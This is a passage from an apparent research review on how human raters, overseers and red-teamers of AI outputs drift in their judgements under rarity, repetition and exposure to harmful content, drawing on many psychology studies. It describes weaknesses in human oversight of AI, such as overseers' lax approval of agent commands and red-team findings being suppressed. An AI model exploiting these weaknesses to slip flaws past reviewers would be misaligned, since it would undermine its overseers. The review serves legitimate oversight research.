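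A second experiment, with 48 people judging whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, gave similar results, except that people who had feedback first did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. They seem to have kept the strict criterion they had just learned.

Feedback also matters when people have to search for the target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. When Ts were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed them more often and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but raised more false alarms. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that randomly assigns people to receive feedback or not.

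The evidence that feedback makes people stricter is much stronger than the evidence that its absence makes them more lenient. In the pooled data, Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards strictness in studies that gave feedback after every trial. They also describe recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which removing feedback cancelled the low-prevalence effect but did not reverse it. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found much the same on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images for prizes. In the study, 803 people judged whether skin marks were cancerous. They were clearly stricter when cancer was rare if they got feedback, and very slightly more lenient if they didn't, though the second difference could easily be chance. Medical expertise made no difference to these shifts. People were also stricter on a set of images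 if the previous set had feedback and few cancers, and the length of the gap between sets, which could be days, had no significant effect.

Feedback may matter largely because it shows people how rare the target is. If so, telling them should also make them stricter. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers received no feedback but knew whether prevalence was high or low, and without a correction key they still missed more when it was low. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a similar case. Students practised sorting images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal with feedback, then did the main task without it, knowing what share of the cells was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, since voting helps only when most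 people are right. Levari's students knew that blue dots would become less common but not how rare they would be, which may be why the warning didn't make them stricter.

In another experiment on DiagnosUs, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells among unlabelled images at 20%. They mixed in images that came with feedback and varied the share of cancerous cells in those. People missed fewer cancers in the unlabelled images when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. Labellers therefore seem to decide how readily to call a cell cancerous partly from the examples they get feedback on, which is one reason developers might plant known errors in the work that raters check.

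### What to expect from AI raters

Suppose a model used to invent a citation in 20% of its answers and a new version does so in 2%. Raters who learn after each answer whether they were right should need more evidence before flagging a citation and stop checking sooner, so they should miss a larger share of the remaining inventions. Raters who get no feedback should begin to flag harmless answers, such as one that cites a real article with a slightly wrong title. Both predictions are inferred from experiments in which people judged dots, faces, X-rays and cells, not AI outputs. The prediction about raters with feedback is more likely to hold.

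The study closest to AI review better fits the prediction for raters without feedback. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined systems in which an AI handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. The researchers asked 226 people to sort 150 such cases, all images of galaxies, into smooth and non-smooth. People who saw a very uneven mix of the two types more often gave the rare label to galaxies of the common type, whichever type that was. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and doubted themselves when they kept giving the same answer.

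Raters' conditions often lie between these extremes. A rater might get feedback on a few test items a week, or a monthly accuracy score. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given only at the end of a block of trials, though all six comparisons came from one publication. Overseers of agents get little explicit feedback, but if nearly every command they have approved has turned out fine, they have a good idea of how rare the dangerous ones are. They are therefore more likely to require too strong a reason before refusing a command than to start refusing harmless ones.

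Whether a rater's standard shifts also depends on the type of flaw. Raters can widen a category only if there are borderline cases to include, and rudeness, flattery and overconfidence have many. A cited article either exists or doesn't, so a rater who looks up every reference has little room to change her standard, although she may still stop looking them up.

Either shift would distort a developer's picture of its progress. If 20% of the old model's answers are flawed, a rater who flags 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones flags 24% of all answers. If only 2% of the new model's answers are flawed and she judges them the same way, she flags about 11%. If she becomes more reluctant to flag, catching 60% of flawed answers and flagging 3% of sound ones, she flags about 4% in total, and the new model looks better than it would have under her old standard. If she instead flags more readily,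 and the share of sound answers she flags rises to 15%, she flags about 16% in total, a drop of only a third even though the flaw has become ten times rarer.

The effect also occurred in reverse in one of Levari's experiments. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, students stopped calling some of the in-between dots blue. The analysis included only 22 students. If the result carries over to AI outputs, raters without feedback would begin to excuse milder flattery when a model starts to flatter users more often, because they would see so much that is worse.

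## Whether repeated exposure dulls or sharpens the response to a flaw

A rater who checks 10,000 answers a year will see 200 invented citations if 2% of the answers contain one. The flaw is rare in her work, but few people will have seen it as often. The experiments on rarity can't show how those 200 encounters affect her, because they varied the share of items that were flawed, not the number of flawed items people had already seen. Research on repetition has found that people respond less and less to some familiar things and become much better at spotting others.

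### Habituation to warnings

Security warnings resemble AI errors in that people see them often and seldom suffer for ignoring one. In the five-day brain-imaging and eye-tracking study from the first section, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people for half an hour a day. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the warnings were. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another 20 appeared just as often but looked different each time, with changes such as a red background or an animation. The other images showed ordinary software, some repeated and some new, so that the researchers could separate the effects of repetition from those of tiredness.

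People fixated on an average of 9.1 points in each warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, they made about three-quarters of a fixation fewer after three repeats of a warning, and they regained roughly half of that loss overnight. Activity in brain areas that process images followed a similar pattern, but by the fifth day the researchers could no longer detect overnight recovery. When a warning's appearance kept changing, fixations fell about a third more slowly within the day.

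People can look less at a warning and still obey it, so the team also ran a three-week field experiment. The 102 students in the analysis downloaded and ranked three apps every weekday on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had built but said was not theirs. Before each download, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers told students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and students had to pass a quiz on this rule before they began. Over the three weeks, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64%. It fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose warnings varied.

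The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so the decline didn't depend on seeing a large number of them. They also still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6.0 out of 7 and about the safe ones at 2.0. They may have stopped reading closely, or they may have read the warnings and taken the risk because installing a forbidden app had no visible consequences. After a day or more without warnings, the odds that a student would reject a risky app roughly doubled, which favours habituation over a lasting change of mind.

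Habituation to one message can also spread to others that look like it. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". A security warning appeared in place of the score after the first picture for half of the participants, and after the fifteenth for the other half, who had by then dismissed 14 score boxes.

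One of the warnings, a request for the user's location, looked very similar to the score box. About 25% of people clicked through it when it came first, and about 46% did so after 14 score boxes. A request to install a browser extension looked slightly less like the score box, and acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%, an increase that was only just statistically significant. Acceptance did not change reliably for two messages that looked quite different, although so few people accepted one of them that a small effect would have been hard to detect.

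Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. They dismissed it no faster after 15 pictures than after one, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the other results. The researchers concede that people may partly have been learning where to click. A later article with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another brain-imaging study. In these, habituation spread less when the warning looked different from everyday notifications or required a different action. The article also notes that habituation may spread even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification.

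If an AI agent uses the same dialog box to ask permission to read a file and to delete one, users who stop paying attention to the first request may also stop paying attention to the second. Raters face a similar problem. They may read dozens of real citations for every invented one, and the two look exactly the same. If a rater becomes less inclined to check references, the cause may be the real citations she has read rather than the invented ones.

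### Alerts with nothing new in them

A repeated warning also tends to carry less information than the first one, and people may ignore it for that reason alone. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate this effect from habituation in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. The clinicians' software showed them about 1.3 million reminders, for instance to offer a vaccine or order a test, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

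About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders repeated one she had already received about the same patient that year. For every five percentage points that this share rose, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder. The share ranged from about 17% to 35% among the middle half of clinicians, and the estimate implies a drop in acceptance of about a third across that range. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a further 30% drop. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Drug alerts showed a similar but less certain pattern, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall.

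If repetition itself makes people less responsive, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues had enough data to follow six new reminders, and acceptance followed this pattern for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. It probably fell because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

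The researchers think clinicians learn how often an alert is worth acting on and respond about that often. That would be a change in criterion, and a fairly sensible one. Clinicians dismissed 88% of repeats when they had dismissed the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Some of these dismissals may therefore reflect an earlier decision that was right, but nobody checked which ones were mistakes.

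Six reminders are not much evidence against habituation, and an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite found that doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The new reminders may also have arrived too late to show a decline. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If habituation spreads between messages that look alike, clinicians would have responded less to a new reminder in the same format from its first day.

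The two halves of the study apply to different kinds of AI work. An overseer who gets the same request about the same file for the fifth time is like a clinician who gets a repeated reminder, and dismissing it without much thought may do no harm. A rater who sees her 200th invented citation is more like a clinician who gets a familiar reminder about a new patient, because the type of error is the same but it makes a different answer worse.

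### How earlier items change the look of later ones

Long exposure can alter perception as well as attention. Kompaniez, Abbey and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Adaptation Aftereffects in the Perception of Radiological Images*, using mammograms, where dense tissue looks cloudy and fatty tissue looks streaked. Six people without medical training, including two of the researchers, took part in one or more of the experiments. They looked at dense or fatty images for a minute and then judged blends of the two. Blends looked fattier than they were after dense images, and denser after fatty images. This also happened when the blends came from mammograms that people hadn't been looking at, so they had adapted to a type of tissue and not just to one picture. The images they stared at also came to look less distinctive.

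Adaptation can also make unusual things easier to find. In *Adaptation and visual search in mammographic images* (Kompaniez-Dunigan, Abbey and colleagues, 2015), ten people without medical training searched sections of mammograms for a faint bright spot that stood in for a tumour. Looking at images of dense tissue for five minutes made them about 14% faster at finding spots in dense tissue, and five minutes of fatty tissue made them 13% faster in fatty tissue. Gains on the type of tissue they hadn't just viewed were smaller and not statistically reliable, so general practice can't explain the result. The researchers suggest that the visual system discounts a familiar background, so whatever doesn't belong to it stands out.

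Accuracy stayed between 70% and 80% throughout, so people found the spots sooner but did not find more of them. The benefit may not extend to every kind of adaptation. In *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images*, people who adapted to blurred or sharpened mammograms saw later ones as sharper or blurrier, but were not clearly better at finding targets.

Whether adaptation helps a rater would then depend on whether the flaw is part of the background. If nearly every answer opens with the same empty compliment, she will probably notice the compliment less. But she might react more strongly than a newcomer to an insult among those polite answers.

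Over a few seconds, judgements can shift towards what a person has just seen, which psychologists call serial dependence. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) showed 13 radiologists an irregular shape, standing in for a tumour, on a mammogram for half a second. The radiologists then adjusted a second shape until it matched the one they remembered. Their answers shifted towards the previous shape by about 13% of the difference between the two. The shape two back also had some influence, but the researchers detected none from the shape three back. The pull was strongest between similar shapes, and for the radiologists it disappeared when the two were far apart on the screen. Eleven students showed a pull of about 14%, so medical expertise gave no protection.

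Manassi and colleagues suggest that viewing time may determine which effect is stronger, with brief glimpses pulling the next judgement towards the previous image and long inspection pushing it away. They leave that for later experiments, along with whether real tumours also produce serial dependence. For raters, serial dependence would mostly add noise, because an answer would look slightly worse than it is after a bad one and slightly better after a good one. It would produce a steady drift only if the order of the answers were lopsided. Studies found both effects using images that people saw for seconds or minutes, so they are weak evidence about what months of reading do.

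### Defective sentences that come to sound acceptable

Linguists have studied how people respond to repeated flaws in text for more than 20 years, although the flaws they study are grammatical, not factual. They ask people to rate how acceptable various sentences sound, and often find that a flawed type of sentence earns higher ratings as people read more examples of it, an effect called satiation.

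Lu, Frank and Degen (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Syntactic Satiation in Extraction from Islands*, pooled 25 experiments on seven types of defective English question. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 1 (completely acceptable). Ratings of questions like "What does John know that a bottle of fell on the floor?" rose by an estimated 0.0168 with each repetition, which is about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, or one point after ten repetitions. An earlier experiment found a gap of about one point between these questions and well-formed ones, so ten repetitions would be enough to close it.

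Questions like "Who does John wonder whether Mary likes?" gained 0.0303 per repetition, which would close the gap in about 12 repetitions. Both projections assume that ratings climb at a steady rate. Lu and colleagues warn that satiation usually slows down, so the true gains are probably smaller. They also found signs that experiments with no effect had gone unpublished for two of the seven types, including the "whether" questions. Another type, such as "How many did John buy books?", showed no evidence of satiation.

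Ratings of the "bottle" questions rose about twice as fast in experiments that also gave people a plain statement of the same content, and the "whether" questions showed a similar difference. If knowing a sentence's intended meaning makes the sentence easier to get used to, the same may apply to raters, who have usually just read the user's request and know roughly what the answer should contain.

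One possible explanation is that people try to balance their answers. In an experiment full of bad sentences, they may feel they have said "unacceptable" too often and start to say it less. This resembles the self-doubt that may have led people in the galaxy-sorting study to overuse the rare label. Lu, Lassiter and Degen (2021), in *Syntactic satiation is driven by speaker-specific adaptation*, tested the idea with 106 people, who rated three types of defective question along with equal numbers of well-formed questions and jumbled strings of words. If people were balancing their answers, their average rating should have moved towards the middle of the scale. Instead, it passed the middle and kept rising. Ratings of the defective questions rose by an estimated 0.14 to 0.29 over the 75 trials, relative to the well-formed ones. Ratings of the well-formed and jumbled items did not change reliably.

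Other explanations assume that the sentences really do become easier or more familiar. Reading one sentence may make the next one with the same structure easier to process, an effect psychologists call priming. Or people may learn to hold an awkward structure in memory with less effort. The three researchers also proposed that readers learn how a particular speaker talks. Each new example would then make readers expect the construction from that speaker, and so find it more acceptable.

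Only the last explanation predicts that changing the speaker would undo some of the gain. In a second experiment with 271 people, each type of sentence came from its own cartoon character. After 15 examples of a defective type, some people read more of it from the same character and others from a new one. With the new character, ratings were lower for two of the three types, by 0.15 for the "whether" questions and 0.07 for the "bottle" questions. Ratings were still higher than at the start, so people had got used partly to the speaker and partly to the construction.

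Satiation spreads from one defect to another, much as habituation to notifications does. In each of two experiments in *Satiation effects generalize across island types* (Lu, Wright and Degen, 2022), more than 900 people read 12 ordinary or defective questions and then rated a new set. Compared with people who had read ordinary questions, those who had read "whether" questions rated "bottle" questions 0.06 higher, and those who had read "bottle" questions rated them about 0.15 higher. In the reverse experiment, ratings of "whether" questions rose by 0.10 after "bottle" questions and by 0.16 after "whether" questions. Roughly half of the effect therefore carried over to a defect that people had not yet seen in the experiment.

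Brown, Fanselow and colleagues argue in *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* (2021) that the type of defect hardly matters. Their three experiments, in English and German, used sentences with many different structures, ranging from unacceptable to perfect. Ratings of sentences in the middle of the range rose early in the session, whatever the construction, and levelled off below full acceptability. Ratings of very bad and very good sentences didn't change. This fits the results for the jumbled strings, whose ratings never improved. But it conflicts with some earlier experiments, in which two types of sentence started with similar ratings and only one improved.

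If the result of Brown and colleagues extends to AI outputs, raters are most likely to become lenient about mild flaws. A stiff phrase, a needless summary or a little flattery makes an answer somewhat worse but still acceptable, and a rater's scores for such answers could rise gradually within her first session. She should still give gibberish a low score. The speaker experiment also suggests that a rater who works on a single model may get used to that model's habits in particular, and that switching to another model could make her stricter again for a while. None of this research concerns facts, so it has little bearing on whether she will accept a citation she knows is invented.

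### Exposure as training

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that the people who read the most AI-written text were the best at recognising it, which suggests that familiarity does not only dull people's response. They hired nine freelancers to judge whether a person or a model had written each magazine or news article. Every round contained 60 articles, half by people and half by a model given the same titles. The freelancers highlighted the passages that had given them clues and explained each decision in a paragraph. The researchers did not train them or tell them which articles they had got wrong.

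Four of the nine participants either didn't use language models or used them only for things other than writing. They identified 57% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The other five, who often used models for writing and editing, identified 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. Those averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second, with a criterion close to neutral in both. The frequent users were therefore far better at telling the articles apart, not just more inclined to label an article AI-written. The first group was nearly as confident, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

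The five frequent users then judged four more rounds. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, but their individual results varied more. The table gives the share of AI-written articles each of them identified.

| Annotator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, told to evade detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
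| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Annotator 2 had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that AI models overuse. In the Claude round, this annotator missed a fifth of the AI articles and flagged 30% of the human ones as AI. Annotator 3 treated informal writing as a sign of a human author, and o1-Pro's articles were informal enough to pass as human-written. People who learn to detect AI writing from one model's habits can therefore fail when those habits change, and they may not notice.

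The study can't prove that exposure created the skill. The researchers first tested five people, noticed that the one who edited AI text every day was almost perfect, and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. People who are already good at judging prose may be more likely to take up such work. But the annotators' explanations do point to learning. Inexperienced annotators suspected any fancy word, while frequent users named the particular words and sentence patterns that models repeat, which people learn to recognize only by reading a lot of AI text.

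Radiologists show the same kind of gain. Kompaniez-Dunigan and colleagues cite studies in which experienced readers found abnormalities faster and more accurately than inexperienced ones, and in which novices improved with training. Psychologists call this perceptual learning, and it tends to be narrow. Manassi and colleagues found that radiologists with years of experience reading mammograms were no better than students at matching invented shapes. The radiologists' average error was 9.2 steps on the researchers' scale, compared with 8.9 for the students.

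Perceptual learning and habituation can look alike, because in both cases people spend less effort on something familiar. *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) notes that habituation usually fades after a break, whereas perceptual learning can last. If a rater works faster than she did last year, her speed alone doesn't show whether she is skimming or needs less time to see what is wrong. The English mammogram readers seem to have needed less time, since they sped up without a clear loss of detections.

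A rater may also become better at spotting a flaw and more tolerant of it at the same time. According to Lu, Lassiter and Degen, readers learn what to expect from a speaker, and the expected sentences then sound more acceptable. Frequent users of AI models in the study by Russell and colleagues had also learned what to expect, which let them identify AI-written text. The researchers asked them who had written each article, not how good it was. A rater who immediately recognises a stock phrase might still score it higher than she did a year ago because she now regards it as normal.

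### What seems to decide the direction

None of these studies varied the conditions that might determine whether repeated exposure makes people better at noticing a flaw or indifferent to it. The studies also differ in many other ways, but comparing them is still useful.

People who got better at noticing something were usually looking for it. Russell's annotators had to find signs of AI writing and justify their answers in a paragraph, and the volunteers who adapted to mammograms had to find a bright spot. In the Batman experiment, by contrast, the boxes were an obstacle to people's task. But telling people what to look for isn't enough. The students in the app study knew exactly which permissions to reject, and they still let more of them through each week. Their main job was to rank apps, and each time they rejected one they had to find another. A preference annotator is in much the same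 position if her main job is to choose the more helpful of two answers and watching for invented references is a minor item in her guidelines.

Habituation is, almost by definition, a response to things that recur without consequences, so it matters whether a flaw has any. The students' phones worked as well after a forbidden download as before, and clinicians who dismissed a repeated reminder usually saw nothing go wrong. A professional editor of AI drafts has to deal with every clumsy phrase she finds, and her clients may complain about those she misses. Most raters only enter a score, and if they are paid the same whether or not they catch a flaw, they gain nothing by looking for it.

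The effect of feedback is harder to assess because the evidence seems to conflict. Russell's annotators performed very well without feedback during the study, but they had probably had plenty beforehand. When people ask a model for a draft, they know that a model wrote it, so every draft they read is a labeled example. Participants in the satiation experiments had no such feedback, because they were giving opinions about how sentences sounded and had no correct answers to check them against.

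Two raters could therefore read the same 200 invented citations in a year, with one getting better at spotting them and the other getting worse. The first looks up every reference. Each time she finds that an article doesn't exist, she learns a little more about what invented references look like, such as a real researcher's name attached to a title that fits the question too neatly. The second reads the references without checking them, so she takes nearly all the invented ones for real and mostly practises overlooking them.

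## Repeated exposure to harmful content among red-teamers and safety reviewers

Red-teamers and safety labellers can recognise a threat or a racist joke without looking anything up, but they rely partly on their own reactions to judge how bad it is. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, lists "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" among the questions that need a human tester. It also warns that testers may see a far larger amount of disturbing material than other people do. If they get used to it, they could still identify harmful outputs correctly but rate them as less serious.

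Psychologists have proposed a way this could happen. Reading about the same wrong several times makes people less angry about it, and they then judge it more mildly because they partly use their anger to judge how wrong something is. This milder judgment is called the moral repetition effect.

### Slightly milder judgements

The psychologist Daniel Effron tested this idea in *The Moral Repetition Effect* (2022), which reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants. People rated wrongs they had already read about as less unethical than new ones, but only by two or three points on a 100-point scale. The exposures were minutes apart, so the effect might not have lasted.

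In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) sent news headlines to people's phones for 15 days, including false ones about wrongdoing by companies, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. On the sixteenth day, 607 people rated how unethical the conduct was in eight headlines they had already received and eight new ones. The average rating was 79.40 for the familiar headlines and 80.85 for the new ones. Repetition lowered the ratings by an estimated 1.43 points.

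That is a very small effect. If people's individual differences follow a bell curve, about 55% rated the familiar wrongs as milder on average and 45% rated them as worse. On a four-step severity scale, the same shift would lower about one rating in 23 by one step.

The effect grew with repetition, but each extra exposure added less. Each time the number of exposures doubled, the rating fell by about half a point, so a headline that people saw 16 times lost a little over two points. If the same curve continued to 200 exposures, the loss would be about four points, though nobody has tested that many.

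People also reported less anger about the familiar headlines, and Pillai and colleagues attribute about one point of the drop to this. They link another quarter of a point to the wrongs seeming less unusual. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself, because people rated their anger and the wrongness of the act in the same survey, and judging an act more mildly may have led them to report less anger. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis can't establish the cause.

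Repetition could also make a wrong seem worse, because a story that keeps turning up may look notorious. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, compared this effect with the dulling of emotion in five experiments with 3,939 people. The repeated stories came from several news outlets or social media users. Repetition still lowered condemnation in three of the experiments. The online supplement reports a drop of 1.87 points among 1,003 people who saw headlines from different outlets, and 3.09 points among 807 people who saw posts from different users. In another experiment, the researchers told people that each repeated story had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled people's emotions but no longer made their judgements milder.

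A safety labeller might therefore stay strict about a common failure if she knows that many users have complained about it. Expecting others to see her ratings may not be enough, since the effect was no smaller for the half of the 807 people who had to imagine that their ratings would appear on social media.

### New examples of a familiar harm

All of these experiments repeated the same wrongs, usually in identical words. A safety labeller rarely reads the same threat twice, but may read hundreds of different ones. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to survive changes in wording, but they haven't tested this. Even if it does, people would still be reading about one event several times, whereas a labeller has to judge each new threat separately.

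Research on films comes closer to the situation of red-teamers and safety reviewers. In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, 1,000 American parents watched six short scenes in random order and gave the youngest age at which a child should see each film. The average age fell from 16.9 years at the start to 13.9 at the end for violent films, and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sexual content. Both drops were much larger than the shift in the headline experiments, and every scene was new. The study suggests that the film industry's own raters may be changing in the same way. Some of the drop may not be desensitization, however, because parents gave their first answer before they knew how extreme the other scenes would be.

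A follow-up study, *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018), casts doubt on the idea that fading emotion was the cause. It randomly assigned 610 parents to watch four clips, in varied order, of gun violence that seemed either justified, such as self-defence, or unjustified. Parents became more upset as they watched. Yet those who saw justified violence grew more willing to let their child see such films than those who saw unjustified violence, and they also came to see the violence as more justified. Romer and colleagues conclude that the parents were coming to regard it as normal.

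Safety labellers could become lenient in the same way while still finding the material unpleasant. A labeller who reads many violent passages in crime stories may begin to accept the fictional setting as an excuse more readily. Asking her whether she feels numb would not reveal the change. However, participants in both studies watched only a few clips, and deciding what a child may watch is a different task from rating harm.

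The volunteers on Levari's ethics board became stricter when clearly unethical proposals grew rare. Red-teamers are in the opposite position because they spend their days producing harmful outputs.

### What professional moderators believe

Content moderators, who review posts for online platforms, have worked with harmful content for longer than AI red-teamers have. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested 199 moderators in India and the Philippines during their working day. The moderators first rated 16 headlines about COVID-19 for interest. After another task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the familiar headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Repetition had a similar effect on true and false headlines.

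In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, some judged how accurate the headlines were when they first saw them, instead of how interesting they were. For these moderators, repetition no longer made false headlines more believable. A labeller who checks each claim while reading may therefore be better protected than one who scores only tone.

The experiments show that professional experience doesn't make people immune to repetition. However, they concern belief and provide little evidence about how people judge severity. A moderator could believe a false claim more after reading it twice and still think it just as harmful. Lin and colleagues also repeated identical headlines, and they didn't compare new moderators with those who had done the job for years.

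### Numbness and distress

Most of the direct evidence about red-teamers concerns how they feel. *AURA* (2024) reports a survey of 67 people who moderate, label or generate harmful content, and interviews with 22 such workers. Only nine of the survey respondents were red-teamers. One interviewee said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud a reviewer's judgement. Another felt both hardened and hypersensitive. One survey respondent reported feeling less empathy, and another could no longer watch programmes about violence or crimes against children.

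Simple numbness doesn't explain these accounts. People who spent more hours a week with the content tended to sleep worse. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing material more often were also more distressed. If repeated exposure mainly dulled people's reactions, we would expect them to be less distressed, although distress at work may build up even as the response to each new item weakens.

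Red-teamers face an additional strain because they have to provoke the harmful output themselves. Some workers in *AURA* felt worse about themselves the better they were at it. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not help much. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. They showed physical signs of stress even when they could communicate with the character only by text. But red-teamers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their work.

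According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), there has been little research on how the work affects red-teamers' mental health. There seems to be even less on how it affects their judgement. None of these studies tracked severity ratings by length of service, so the remark about clouded judgement remains one person's impression. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis that working conditions change what raters tolerate also lacks such data. Distressed workers need support whether or not their ratings have changed, and a worker who feels fine may still have become too lenient.

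### Returning to familiar attacks

Experience could also affect which failures red-teamers look for. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) argue in *STAR* that red-teamers with open-ended instructions may drift towards weaknesses they know or can easily exploit. They would then produce many versions of the same finding and cover little else. Rewards for finding obvious harms could make this worse.

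To solve this, the researchers used a computer program that generated each assignment by randomly choosing the rule to break, the kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, the social group to target. The 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a model. The researchers mapped a sample of these by subject alongside two earlier red-teaming collections and judged from the map that their own conversations were less clustered.

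The study's counts are less clear. The researchers sorted the conversations into 20 themes, and the three most common account for 56% of the new sample, compared with 52% and 43% of the earlier collections. The new assignments deliberately concentrated on stereotypes, hate speech and medical topics, so the higher share doesn't mean the method failed. It suggests that random assignments move people's attention to the areas a developer chooses, which is useful if red-teamers have been avoiding those areas. The study didn't follow individuals over time, so it can't show whether red-teamers become more repetitive with experience.

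For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults suggested by that training and become "less creative". In this account, the search narrows because red-teamers know the system too well, which can happen without long exposure to harmful outputs. In any case, more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience.

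Managers also restricted what people looked for. One participant tested a government chatbot against a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms. Another participant's team discussed only its assigned keywords and had no broader goal. Testers who work from a list like this keep checking for known problems but have little reason to report anything else.

One manager told testers to avoid strategies already documented online, because engineers would have fixed those problems. This steers testers away from familiar attacks, so nobody checks whether an old fault has returned. In other teams, managers hinted that testers should let the defending side win, and one group had to stop after finding a serious weakness. If failure reports become less frequent in such a workplace, the testers may still be noticing every failure. Neither Ren and colleagues nor the other studies counted failures that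 testers noticed but did not report.

### Measuring whether judgements soften

A proper test would start with harmful outputs that the participating raters had never seen. People outside the project would score the outputs for severity, and the researchers would divide them into matched sets, so that those a rater judges in her sixth month are as severe, on average, as those she judged in her first.

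The researchers would also have to assign content to raters at random. For example, half of the raters could see a lot of harassment and little medical misinformation, while the other half saw the reverse. Everyone would work the same hours, and the test items would appear unannounced among their usual work. Weidinger and colleagues have already shown that a large red-teaming project can assign topics at random. If raters became more lenient only about the type of harm they had seen most, general tiredness or a change in the guidelines would be an unlikely explanation. The analysis should use the number of harmful outputs each person had read rather than length of service.

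As with invented citations, raters would identify the problem in each test item before scoring it, so that the researchers could tell whether raters judged the problem more mildly or failed to notice it. Some raters should also report how the item made them feel, to test the supposed role of anger. Only some should be asked, because Brady and Effron were concerned that such questions might draw people's attention to the process under study.

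Comparing veterans with newcomers would be much cheaper, but it could mislead. Ren and colleagues describe one team in which men who were uncomfortable with sexual content moved to other work or left. The people who remain in such a team may look hardened simply because the most sensitive have gone. Even with random assignment, researchers would need to track people who leave and analyse everyone in their original group. They would also have to let raters opt out and avoid giving anyone more disturbing material than the job already involves.

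If the effect is as small as it was for the headlines, the test would have to be large. Pillai and colleagues calculated that their 607 participants, with 16 ratings each, gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points. A company with 50 raters would need almost 200 test ratings from each just to match that total.

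## How finding one error leads reviewers to miss another

An AI answer can contain several errors, and finding one can make a reviewer less likely to find the others. A rater checking medical advice might spot an invented citation in the second paragraph, mark the answer down and miss a wrong dose in the fifth. In 1962 the radiologist William Tuddenham suggested that something similar happens with X-rays, because readers feel satisfied and stop searching once they find an abnormality that makes sense of the image. Radiologists call the effect "satisfaction of search". Many psychologists prefer "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause.

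The effect doesn't depend on long exposure, so it could affect a rater on her first day. Recurring errors matter because she often finds them first. If she has become quick at spotting invented citations, she will often find one early in an answer and may then overlook a less familiar error. Invented citations wouldn't distract her in this way if she had stopped noticing them.

### The added nodule

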